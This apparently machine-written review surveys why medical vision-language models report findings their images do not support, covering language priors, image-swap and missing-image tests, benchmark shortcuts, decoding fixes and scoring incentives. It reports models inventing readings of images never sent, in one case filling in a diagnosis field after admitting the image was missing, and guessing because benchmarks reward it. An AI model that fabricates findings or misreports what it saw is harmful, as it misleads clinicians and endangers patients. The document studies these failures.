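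Other projects confirm that training on bounding boxes can greatly improve localisation. *LocAnyMed* (2026) raised a general localisation model's average F1 score on medical images from 5.7 to 69.2 out of 100. *MedVision* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models failed at precise localisation but improved with training.

The benefit of training a model to draw boxes varies with the task. *MedMO* (2026), a medical model trained this way, reached an average IoU of 0.57 over six tasks, compared with 0.17 for the best competing model. On DeepLesion, a lesion dataset, it scored 0.41 while three other models scored zero, which may reflect a problem with their output format as well as their localisation. On chest X-rays, MedMO's IoU was only 0.16, about the same as Qwen3-VL, a general model.

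## Answers that come from text rather than the image

GPT-4o often gave textbook organ positions for CT slices that researchers had rotated or flipped. In the first Aachen study, GPT-4V recognised only 4 of 47 normal images as normal when the patient details still pointed to a disease. Both results could occur because the language model picks a likely answer from the text and then describes findings that match it, with the image having little influence on either step.

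If models answer from a language prior rather than the image, they should invent findings that are common in radiology reports and give the usual locations. The models in HalluCXR tended to fabricate common findings, and most models in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* placed the tip of the heart on the left in people whose organs are mirrored. But these errors don't prove the cause, because a model that sees the image only vaguely would also rely on the language prior.

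### Why training may allow it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical reason why a model might learn to ignore images. A vision-language model learns by predicting the answers in its training examples, and its loss measures how poor those predictions are. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. The lowest average loss that a model can reach is *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains with both the question and the image. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest is *H*(*A*|*Q*). The difference is the information that the image adds:

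$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

When the answer is easy to guess from the question, a model that ignores the image is penalized only slightly. The image can remove up to one bit of uncertainty when half of the answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes", but at most 0.29 bits when 95% of them are.

Ordinary training examples also come with the right image, so the loss does not constrain what the model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues assume that it then answers as if it had the most probable image for that question, but they did not observe this inside a model. Across their ten subject areas, which range from chest X-rays to scanned documents, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so ignoring images is penalized much more in some areas than in others.

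The prior may gain influence as an answer gets longer. *First Logit Boosting* (2026), which covers general images, reports that as an answer proceeds, the image affects it less and the preceding text affects it more. If the same holds for radiology, the later findings in a long report would be the least reliable.

### What changing the image can prove

In an image-substitution test, researchers ask a model the same question with the original image and again with the image removed, blanked or swapped, then compare the answers. The conclusions they can draw depend on which change they make.

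| Replacement | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| No image, or a blank one | The text is enough to produce this answer, but the model may still use a real image when it has one | The image contributed, or the model refused or fell back on a default answer |
| Another patient's image, same correct answer | Nothing, because the answer should stay the same | The answer depends on something besides the finding |
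| Another patient's image, opposite correct answer | The model ignored the new image or misread it | The image influenced the answer, through the finding or something that often accompanies it, such as a tube |
| The same image with the finding covered | Other parts of the image were enough, or the model guessed | The model used that region, or the black patch confused it |

*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which InternVL3, an open model, was asked which structure a large dark mass was growing from. It answered "pituitary gland" whether it was given the correct image, an unrelated image or a blank one. The text alone was enough to produce this answer, but the model could also have reached it from the correct image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model ignored the image.

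### Readings of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, with ten questions in each, some medical and others on subjects such as birds or paintings. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke in the left half of the brain on a nonexistent MRI and named the artery involved.

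Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Replies on the companies' chat pages mentioned the missing image more often, until the researchers added a line saying there was one attachment. The 60% figure therefore applies best to software that calls the models directly, where an upload can fail without anyone noticing.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose chest X-rays, brain MRIs and three other kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often. This resembles the false alarms models raise on real normal images. However, the researchers asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose.

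In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) used a similar prompt, again with no image, but added the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra ran each combination 100 times. The table shows GPT-5.4's most frequent diagnosis for some of these combinations.

| Stated patient | Missing chest X-ray | Missing brain MRI |
|---|---|---|
| No description | Pneumonia (7%) | Meningioma (1%) |
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax (54%) | Multiple sclerosis (70%) |
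| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis (77%) | Multiple sclerosis (32%) |
| White man, 65 | Chronic lung disease (41%) | Glioma (63%) |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia (43%) | Meningioma (58%) |

Medical students learn to associate many of these diseases with such patients. Vohra notes that the test can't separate social bias from real differences in disease rates, such as the higher rate of sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Either way, GPT-5.4 needed only a one-line description to produce a specific diagnosis.

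Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, nearly always declined. Claude Opus 4.7 declined for every brain MRI and most chest X-rays, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. When he asked about a "skin lesion" instead, it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 answers, Claude acknowledged in its explanation that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field, so a hospital system that stored only that field would record a melanoma.

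These tests show that models can write a convincing reading from text alone, but they don't measure how often models do this when an image is present. Asadi and colleagues think it likely that models sometimes ignore an image they are given, but don't claim that models never use images.

### A chest X-ray test that a text-only model can win

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, but this figure includes lucky guesses. The radiology questions, from a set called VQA-RAD, all had yes/no answers, so a model that scored 75% with images could keep two-thirds of that score by guessing at random.

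The results are more informative on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions with five options each, where guessing scores 20%.

| Model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% |

The paper states that, on every benchmark, each model scored more points without images than it gained when images were added. By the paper's own counts, this is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA, where the images added 39.9 points.

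The researchers then removed every question that at least one of these three models had answered correctly without an image, which left 514 of 2,000. Three models guessing independently would have removed about half the questions, so many of the discarded ones may have been sound. With images, the models scored 39% to 52% on the remaining questions, at least about twice what guessing would achieve, so the images evidently contributed.

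Researchers trained Qwen2.5, a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. Without access to the images, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison on new test questions, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

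The text-only model's top score is strong evidence against the benchmark, because a model with no image input can reach the top only if the questions and answer options contain clues to the correct answer. It is much weaker evidence about the multimodal models. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn their patterns, so we can't tell from its score how the multimodal models reached theirs.

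A model can also score well without the image when every question in a test has the same correct answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 452 yes/no questions to a text-only version of MedGemma. Every finding asked about was present, so the model scored 91.8% by nearly always answering "yes". On questions that included absent findings, its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, about chance level.

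To find questions that can be answered from the text alone, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This check probably misses some of those questions, because GPT-5.1 scored lower under that instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without saying so.

### Blank images in an Italian medical exam

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (November 2025), Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues tested four models on 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, chosen because they seemed to require an image. Each question had a written case history, an image and five options. The researchers replaced the image with a blank one. They ran every question ten times.

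| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret the large drop in GPT-4o's score as the strongest evidence of reliance on the image, and recommend models like it for tasks that depend on visual interpretation. But they also report that the score fell largely because GPT-4o refused to answer. Refusing to interpret a blank image is good behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the model used the real images. A model that guessed well from the case history would lose fewer points and so look less dependent on images, even if it used them just as much.

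The other three models still answered about four in five questions correctly. They may have inferred the diagnosis from the history, as a good doctor often could, or the questions may have been in their training data, a possibility the researchers did not check. The images included electrocardiograms and photographs of skin as well as X-rays and scans, so the figures cover more than radiology.

The models' explanations are better evidence for the proposed cause than their scores. The models often described findings in the blank images that supported the option they had chosen. Some also gave the same answer for the real and blank images but justified it with contradictory descriptions. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to name the type of two brain MRI images. With blank images, it described a bright signal after an injection of contrast agent and chose the wrong answer that matched this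 description. This would be expected if a model chooses an answer first and describes the image afterwards.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Swapping in a different X-ray is a better test than using a blank image, because the model still receives the usual kind of input. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with yes/no questions about findings. For each question a model had answered correctly, they replaced the original X-ray with one for which the same answer was correct and, separately, with one for which the opposite answer was correct. A model that read every X-ray correctly would keep all its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second.

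| System | Answers changed, same answer correct | Answers changed, opposite answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier without a language model | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0% | 0% |

The image made little or no useful difference to the answers of two models. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed.

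Gemma 4, MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL did use the image, but they kept about half of the answers they should have changed. Much of this could come from misreading the new X-ray rather than from a strong language prior, because the image classifier has no language model and still kept 40% of its answers.

Their false alarms also seem to depend on the image. These three models either answered "no" or gave no answer to every question about a finding when shown random noise or a photograph of a cat. On 100 real X-rays without the finding in question, the same models and the classifier answered "yes" 40% to 49% of the time. If the text of the question had decided the answer, they should have answered "no" here too. But noise is obviously not an X-ray, and the prior might favour "yes" only when the model has a plausible chest image.

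The three models changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers when the region that a radiologist had marked was covered. These rates fall between those of two radiologists in the same study, who changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers when they read X-rays with the finding covered. Many findings leave traces elsewhere in the image, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignored the image.

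In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) calculated how much the wording alone of each VQA-RAD question raised the probability that MedGemma gave to the correct answer. This increase predicted only moderately well which questions MedGemma answered correctly and confidently with the image (AUC 0.68). It predicted about as well whether MedGemma kept answering, instead of choosing the option to abstain, after the researchers blurred the image or added noise.

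### Adding a misleading explanation

Text can also sway a model that has the correct image. In *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether statements about PET/CT scans were true or false. These scans combine CT with a map of how actively tissues take up a radioactive sugar. In one experiment, the researchers added a plausible but incorrect explanation, written by either a language model or a clinician. The table shows the share of false statements each model caught.

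| Model | No explanation | Written by a language model | Written by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

Clinicians' explanations made every model miss more false statements, although the change for MedM-VL 2D was very small. With explanations from a language model, Med-Flamingo, an older medical model, caught far fewer false statements, while both Gemini models caught more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' explanations are more persuasive because they resemble the reports that models learned from, and that this fluent text overrides what the image shows.

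Gemini 2.5 Flash may have had little visual judgment for the clinicians' explanations to override. When it was given no explanation, only 50% of the statements it rejected were false. If half of the statements in this experiment were false, as they were in two of the benchmark's four stages, Gemini was also rejecting 96% of the true ones. The explanations would then have made it less likely to reject statements in general, but not much worse at telling true from false. The experiment still shows that text can change a model's verdict on the same scan.

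### When relying on text is right

Radiologists use the patient's history too, and they are right to do so, because identical images can justify different diagnoses. Suppose a faint shadow on a chest X-ray is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. If a patient with fever and a cough had a 40% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, the shadow raises that chance to 67%. If a healthy person had a 2% chance, the shadow raises it to only 6%.

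This argument applies to diagnoses but not to findings. A history of fever makes pneumonia more likely and may prompt a radiologist to search the lungs more carefully, but it doesn't change what the image shows. A model that gives the right diagnosis from the history but reports a nonexistent shadow to support it has still made an error.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (Sussan, Brawley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that relying too much on the image may be a greater risk than relying too much on the text. GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis in 22 of 29 cases that came with a history and four options. It attributed 63% of its decision to the image when it was right and 77% when it was wrong. But there were only seven wrong answers, and the percentages are GPT-4V's own estimates, which may be unrelated to how it reached a diagnosis. The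 researchers did not check them by running the cases without the images or without the histories.

Adding text to the image can make a model's findings more or less accurate. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, gave LLaVA-Med extra text from the original hospital records when it wrote chest X-ray reports. Adding the reason for the examination raised its F1 score for an enlarged heart from 7.5 to 14.4 out of 100, but lowered its score for fluid around the lung from 54.2 to 48.4. Adding the section that compares the X-ray with earlier ones lowered every overall measure of report quality, probably because LLaVA-Med was given only one image.

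### Weakening the language prior

If the prior causes fabricated findings, weakening it while the model writes should reduce them. Contrastive decoding is an attempt to do this without retraining. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy. As *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) explains, the distorted copy leaves the model with little except its prior, so subtracting the second result from the first should cancel the prior and keep what came from the image. In the standard version, each possible next word *w* gets the score

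$$s(w)=(1+\alpha)\,z(w\mid v)-\alpha\,z(w\mid v')$$

where *z* is the model's raw score for the word, *v* the real image, *v′* the distorted one and *α* the strength of the correction.

Suppose the model has to choose between "left" and "right". It gives "left" a probability of 60% with the real image and 80% with the distorted one. The real image makes "left" less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. With *α* = 1, the correction lowers "left" from 60% to 36%, so the model writes "right".

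Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026) tested this method on three medical models in *VGS-Decoding*. They also tested their own gentler version, which adjusts each word's probability according to how much it depends on the image and would lower "left" to 49% in the example above. They tested DoLA too, which contrasts early and late layers of the model instead of distorting the image. The scores combine accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions with the share of reference words that appear in longer answers.

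| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | Standard contrastive | DoLA | Gentler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | VQA-RAD | 53.6 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-Med | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 35.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 39.9 |
| CheXagent | VQA-RAD | 49.2 | 47.8 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| CheXagent | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| MedGemma | VQA-RAD | 56.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| MedGemma | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 43.2 | 43.6 | 48.6 | 52.3 |

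The standard method lowered the score in five of six tests. Kolli and colleagues think it corrects too aggressively for short medical answers, where one anatomical term can decide whether the answer is right. Their gentler version raised all six scores by 0.1 to 9.1 points.

LLaVA-Med's gains of 4.1 and 4.5 points are better evidence about the prior than the largest gains, which were on MedGemma. DoLA did not produce LLaVA-Med's gains, but it achieved more than half of each MedGemma gain without comparing images, so MedGemma may just do badly with ordinary decoding. None of these scores counts fabricated findings, so the study can't show how many fabrications come from the prior.

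Two other methods had larger reported effects on written reports. The one in *CCD* improved a measure of correct clinical content by up to 17%, but it also gives the model the output of a separate X-ray classifier, so the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from a weaker prior. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) targets statements such as "unchanged since the last examination" when the model has no earlier image. These must come from text, since a single X-ray can't show a change over time. Adjusting the model's internal activity lowered hallucination scores by up to 37.3% in BiomedGPT, but LLaVA-Med was harder to steer.

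Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models on each question paired with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, teaching them to decline in the last three cases. Across ten models, the share of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. But in four training runs of one model, it also declined 3.5–25% of questions with the correct image.

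They also tried the remedy their mathematics suggests, which is to reward a model directly for depending on the correct image. On its own, this barely changed the rate of unsupported answers. A model can learn to use images when it has them and still invent one when it doesn't, so the high rates in missing-image tests may be weak evidence of how it reads a real X-ray.

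## What the image encoder, the training data and the reward for guessing contribute

A language prior can decide an answer only when the image has too little influence on it. Researchers have proposed three further explanations for false answers: models lose visual detail or fail to use it, they learn from unrepresentative images and reports, and their training rewards guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Controlled experiments support parts of these explanations, but nobody seems to have tested other parts on medical images.

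### Reading the image and writing the report

In *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested image reading separately from report writing. They scored GPT-4o on the findings that the hospital's reports listed as present in 300 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR.

| GPT-4o's task | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Write a report from the X-ray | 12.3 |
| List the findings from the X-ray | 16.1 |
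| Write a report from a list of the true findings | 87.9 |

The last task is close to copying, so the high score is unsurprising, but it shows that the failure begins when GPT-4o reads the image, before it writes the report. Reading involves both the image encoder and the language model, and this experiment can't separate their contributions to the failure.

GPT-4o's labels probably depended on the image, but only weakly, though Jiang and colleagues conclude that the labels don't depend on the true condition at all. They sorted the X-rays into 13 groups, one for each condition, and compared GPT-4o's labels between groups with a chi-squared test. If the labels had nothing to do with the image and the groups were separate, the result should have been around 144. It was 66, which is too low to be chance, probably because an X-ray with several conditions counted in several groups, which makes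 the groups look alike. In a second check, 5 of 12 comparisons showed a difference.

### Lost pixels and missing slices

Shrinking an image destroys detail. To show that this loss causes errors, researchers have to test the same model on higher-resolution versions of the same images and check whether it makes fewer mistakes.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five open models 6,048 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, half of them about findings that were present. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model built on it, both answered "no" for all 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL still missed every pneumothorax when the researchers retested it on 100 of these X-rays at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of 512 × 512. In a second collection, where radiologists had outlined the air, both models also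 missed all 432 pneumothoraces, including the 144 largest.

Lingshu, another medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, detected 67% of the cases in the first collection and 86% in the second from the 512-pixel images. The smaller images therefore contained enough detail to detect most cases, which is strong evidence that resolution did not cause these omissions. Resolution may still matter for finer findings such as hairline fractures. The high-resolution test covered only X-rays with a pneumothorax, so it can't show whether sharper images reduce false alarms. Patch size is harder to test, because changing it usually means retraining the encoder.

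Seeing only single slices also handicaps a model, but giving it the whole scan doesn't prevent fabrications. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) describes a model that reads entire CT scans. On 2,984 scans, only 19% of its reports of "medical material", a category for objects such as tubes and implants, were correct. Based on the paper's figures, it reported such material in about 1,140 scans and was right in about 220. Some of the other scans may contain real devices that the reference labels omit. Only 44% of its reports of an enlarged heart were correct, even though an enlarged heart is a large finding that spans multiple slices.

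The loss of detail is certain, but its role in fabricated findings remains an argument.

### What the encoder holds

A model may also receive the detail and not use it. To test for this, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a finding from the numbers inside the model. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the probe can also fail when the information is there in a more complex form. *MedProb* (2026) gives examples in which a model answers correctly even though a probe of its internal state gets the answer wrong.

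Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, compared MedGemma's answers with a probe on its image encoder alone.

| Task | MedGemma | Probe, 1 example per class | Probe, 8 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 5 classes | 36.1% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| Abdominal CT, 11 organs | 21.4% | 49.2% | 71.5% |

The probe learned from labelled examples and MedGemma got none, so the comparison favours the probe. With only one example per class, the probe did worse than MedGemma on chest X-rays. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on skin photographs by matching the encoder's output directly to disease names, without any examples. The encoder still beat the full model by 7.7 to 13.2 percentage points on four datasets. This is good experimental evidence that MedGemma fails to use some of what its encoder provides, at least for skin.

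Kale and Bajwa probed the last layer of the language model for pneumothorax. They also measured how well each model's leaning towards "yes" or "no", regardless of its final answer, separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. The last three columns are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Detected | Own leaning | Probe | Probe, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
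| Lingshu | 67.1% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| MedGemma | 37.7% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.891 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.716 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two failing models represent the finding internally but suppress it in their answers. The first collection gives this little support, because the probe found no more than the models' own leanings showed. For Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, the probe's signal and the leanings were both weak. The second collection is better evidence, but the probe may have been detecting chest tubes, which doctors use to drain a pneumothorax. On the few X-rays in the first collection that showed a pneumothorax but no tube, the probe did no better than guessing for either failing model.

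These models can be described more simply as having a weak signal and a badly placed threshold. Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of 2.6% on X-rays with a pneumothorax, so it always answered "no". A threshold that is too low causes false alarms instead. MedGemma detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but also reported it in 68% of X-rays without it. When Kale and Bajwa made HuatuoGPT-Vision answer in one word, its detection of nodules rose from 0.2% to 79%, and its false alarm rate rose by about as much. The same weak signal can therefore lead a model to miss findings or invent them, depending on how the question is worded.

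### Whether the encoder knows left from right

GPT-5.1 mostly reversed left and right, so it must have some information about sides. Cui and colleagues also used everyday images to trace where such information comes from. Accuracy on left–right questions fell to near chance when they removed the encoder's code for horizontal position. When they kept that code but mirrored the positions of the visual tokens in the language model, at most 1% of the answers changed in one test. The language model evidently gets the side from the content of each token, which the encoder supplies.

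Akash and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, trained small classifiers on top of three medical encoders to predict whether one organ was left or right of another. They showed each CT slice both unflipped and flipped, so an answer based only on standard anatomy would be right half the time. The classifiers scored between 82% and 100%, while four complete vision-language models, including MedGemma, scored about 50%. The mirror convention can't explain the vision-language models' scores, because a model that consistently reversed left and right would score close to 0%.

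The study is weak evidence that side errors arise because the language models fail to use information from the encoders. The three encoders don't belong to the four models, and only the classifiers were trained on the task. On scans from another collection, the classifiers' scores fell to between 50% and 70%. Akash and colleagues think the classifiers had learned where organs usually lie in the first collection. Training can also change what a model expresses. The Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained only on answers stopped drawing boxes.

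### Encoders trained on captions

Many image encoders learn by matching pictures to their captions. Critics argue that this gives an encoder little reason to preserve details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact position of an organ. Akash and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million images with captions, and RadDINO, trained on images alone. A classifier with access to all of an encoder's tokens had to put shuffled pictures of organs back in their places. It placed 67.8% of the sets correctly with BiomedCLIP and 64.2% with RadDINO.

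With only one summary vector per image, the scores fell to 0.7% and 22.1%. The caption-trained encoder had preserved the detail in its tokens but not in its summary vector. The two encoders also differ in their training images and design, so this comparison does not establish the effect of captions.

### Common diseases and few normal images

Models trained on some findings much more often than others may learn to report the common ones when uncertain. The over-reporting of common findings in HalluCXR fits this explanation, as does MedGemma's tendency to diagnose basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Wang and colleagues found that MedGemma gave this diagnosis for nearly all lupus cases in one set of skin images. But Google has not published the exact composition of MedGemma's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model's errors favor the conditions that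 appear most often in that data.

MedGemma could describe lupus correctly in words, so it had the medical knowledge. When Wang and colleagues added a description of each disease's appearance to the list of options, accuracy on that set rose from 16.7% to 24.0%. When they attached the descriptions to the wrong diseases, accuracy fell to 12.7%. This suggests that MedGemma was poor at matching disease names to their appearance, which would be expected if its training data included few examples.

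Kale and Bajwa's results are closer to an experiment. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision both started from Qwen2.5-VL but had different medical training. Lingshu detected some pneumothoraces, while HuatuoGPT-Vision detected none. Lingshu also detected 70% of cases of fluid around the lung, compared with 0.7% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters detected only 4.4% of pneumothoraces, so size alone did not solve the problem. Training clearly matters, but the two medical models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to how often particular findings appear in the training data.

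The idea that models fabricate findings because they are trained on too few normal images is still only an argument. Testing it would require retraining a model with more normal images and counting its fabrications, and no one seems to have published such an experiment.

### Reports that mention earlier scans

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with earlier ones, and their reports also mention phone calls, treatments and recommendations. A model trained to reproduce these reports from a single image has to learn to write statements that the image can't support.

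Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2, a text-only model, on real reports, then had it write reports from only a list of each patient's true conditions. By their measure, 71% of the information in its reports was of a kind that nobody could infer from the image, compared with 43% for GPT-4o given the same lists. Radiologists nevertheless judged 46 of 50 Llama-2 reports usable, against 36 of 50 from GPT-4V. Training on real reports evidently taught Llama-2 both the style radiologists like and the unsupported statements that come with it. Testing Llama-2 before this training would have made the comparison cleaner.

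If models mention nonexistent earlier reports because their training reports mention earlier ones, removing those mentions from the training data should reduce the problem. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) removed them from MIMIC-CXR and retrained an existing system on the result. The system's reports then scored 2.57 points higher out of 100 on BERTScore, which measures how closely they match the reference reports in meaning. But this score doesn't measure how many unsupported mentions disappeared.

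Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, did count them. They had GPT-4 clean 19,806 reports and used these in two ways. In plain fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the cleaned reports. In preference tuning, it learned from pairs, each consisting of a cleaned report and its original. The standard version minimises

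$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where *x* is the X-ray with its background text, *y_w* the cleaned report, *y_l* the original, *π* the model in training and *π₀* the same model before tuning. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the strength of the correction. The loss falls when the cleaned report gains probability relative to the original. Plain fine-tuning has no such comparison, and because the two reports share most of their words, it can make both more likely.

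| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Plain fine-tuning on cleaned reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference tuning, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference tuning, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference tuning, changed lines only | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

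The last column covers only 33 studies that a radiologist or trainee read, while the others cover 1,383. Preference tuning cut mentions of earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while plain fine-tuning barely changed them. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone isn't enough. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the mentions from the reports, and the researchers had chosen reports containing the letters "compar", which are especially likely to refer to earlier exams. Even after cleaning, these reports may have mentioned earlier exams about as often as ordinary ones do, so the experiment doesn't rule out the training data as a cause.

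The version with the 4.8-fold reduction had major errors in 85% of reports, compared with 64% before tuning, although Salehi and colleagues cite the reduction as having maintained clinical accuracy. The increase amounts to seven reports and could be chance, but no version of preference tuning lowered the share of reports with major errors.

The evidence that training reports cause models to write statements about earlier scans is strong, but it doesn't necessarily show that the reports also cause fabricated findings. Preference tuning removed the statements about earlier scans, which the model could stop writing without getting any better at reading the X-ray.

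### The score for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models guess because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. If a model's best diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.3 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Training for high scores therefore favours a model that always answers.

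They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test of such rules on text-only questions, corrects.) The 30% guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should decline. A diagnosis with an 80% chance of being right would still be worth giving, at 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points.

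The reward for guessing explains why an unsure model answers at all, but not why it reports disease. On a normal X-ray, "normal" is correct and earns the full point. Guessing disease improves a model's score only if disease is the answer to most of the questions, as in Wang and Li's yes/no test, or if the wording implies it. The reward for guessing therefore probably leads to fabricated findings only in combination with skewed data or leading questions.

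Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Their clearest example is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A finding on an X-ray differs from a birthday because the evidence is in the pixels, and a better reader could find it. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", so Salehi and colleagues, who apply the argument to radiology, go too far in calling hallucination "mathematically inevitable".

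### Guessing on medical images

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, shows how much ordinary scoring rewards guessing. When researchers removed the figures from the questions, GPT-5 declined to answer 260 of them. When told to guess, it answered 250 and got 25% right, slightly above the 20% expected by chance. By declining, it had missed about 62 correct answers under ordinary scoring. If each wrong answer had subtracted one point, the same guesses would have lowered its score by about 125 points overall. GPT-5 declined despite the incentive to guess, so its training had not removed the habit of declining.

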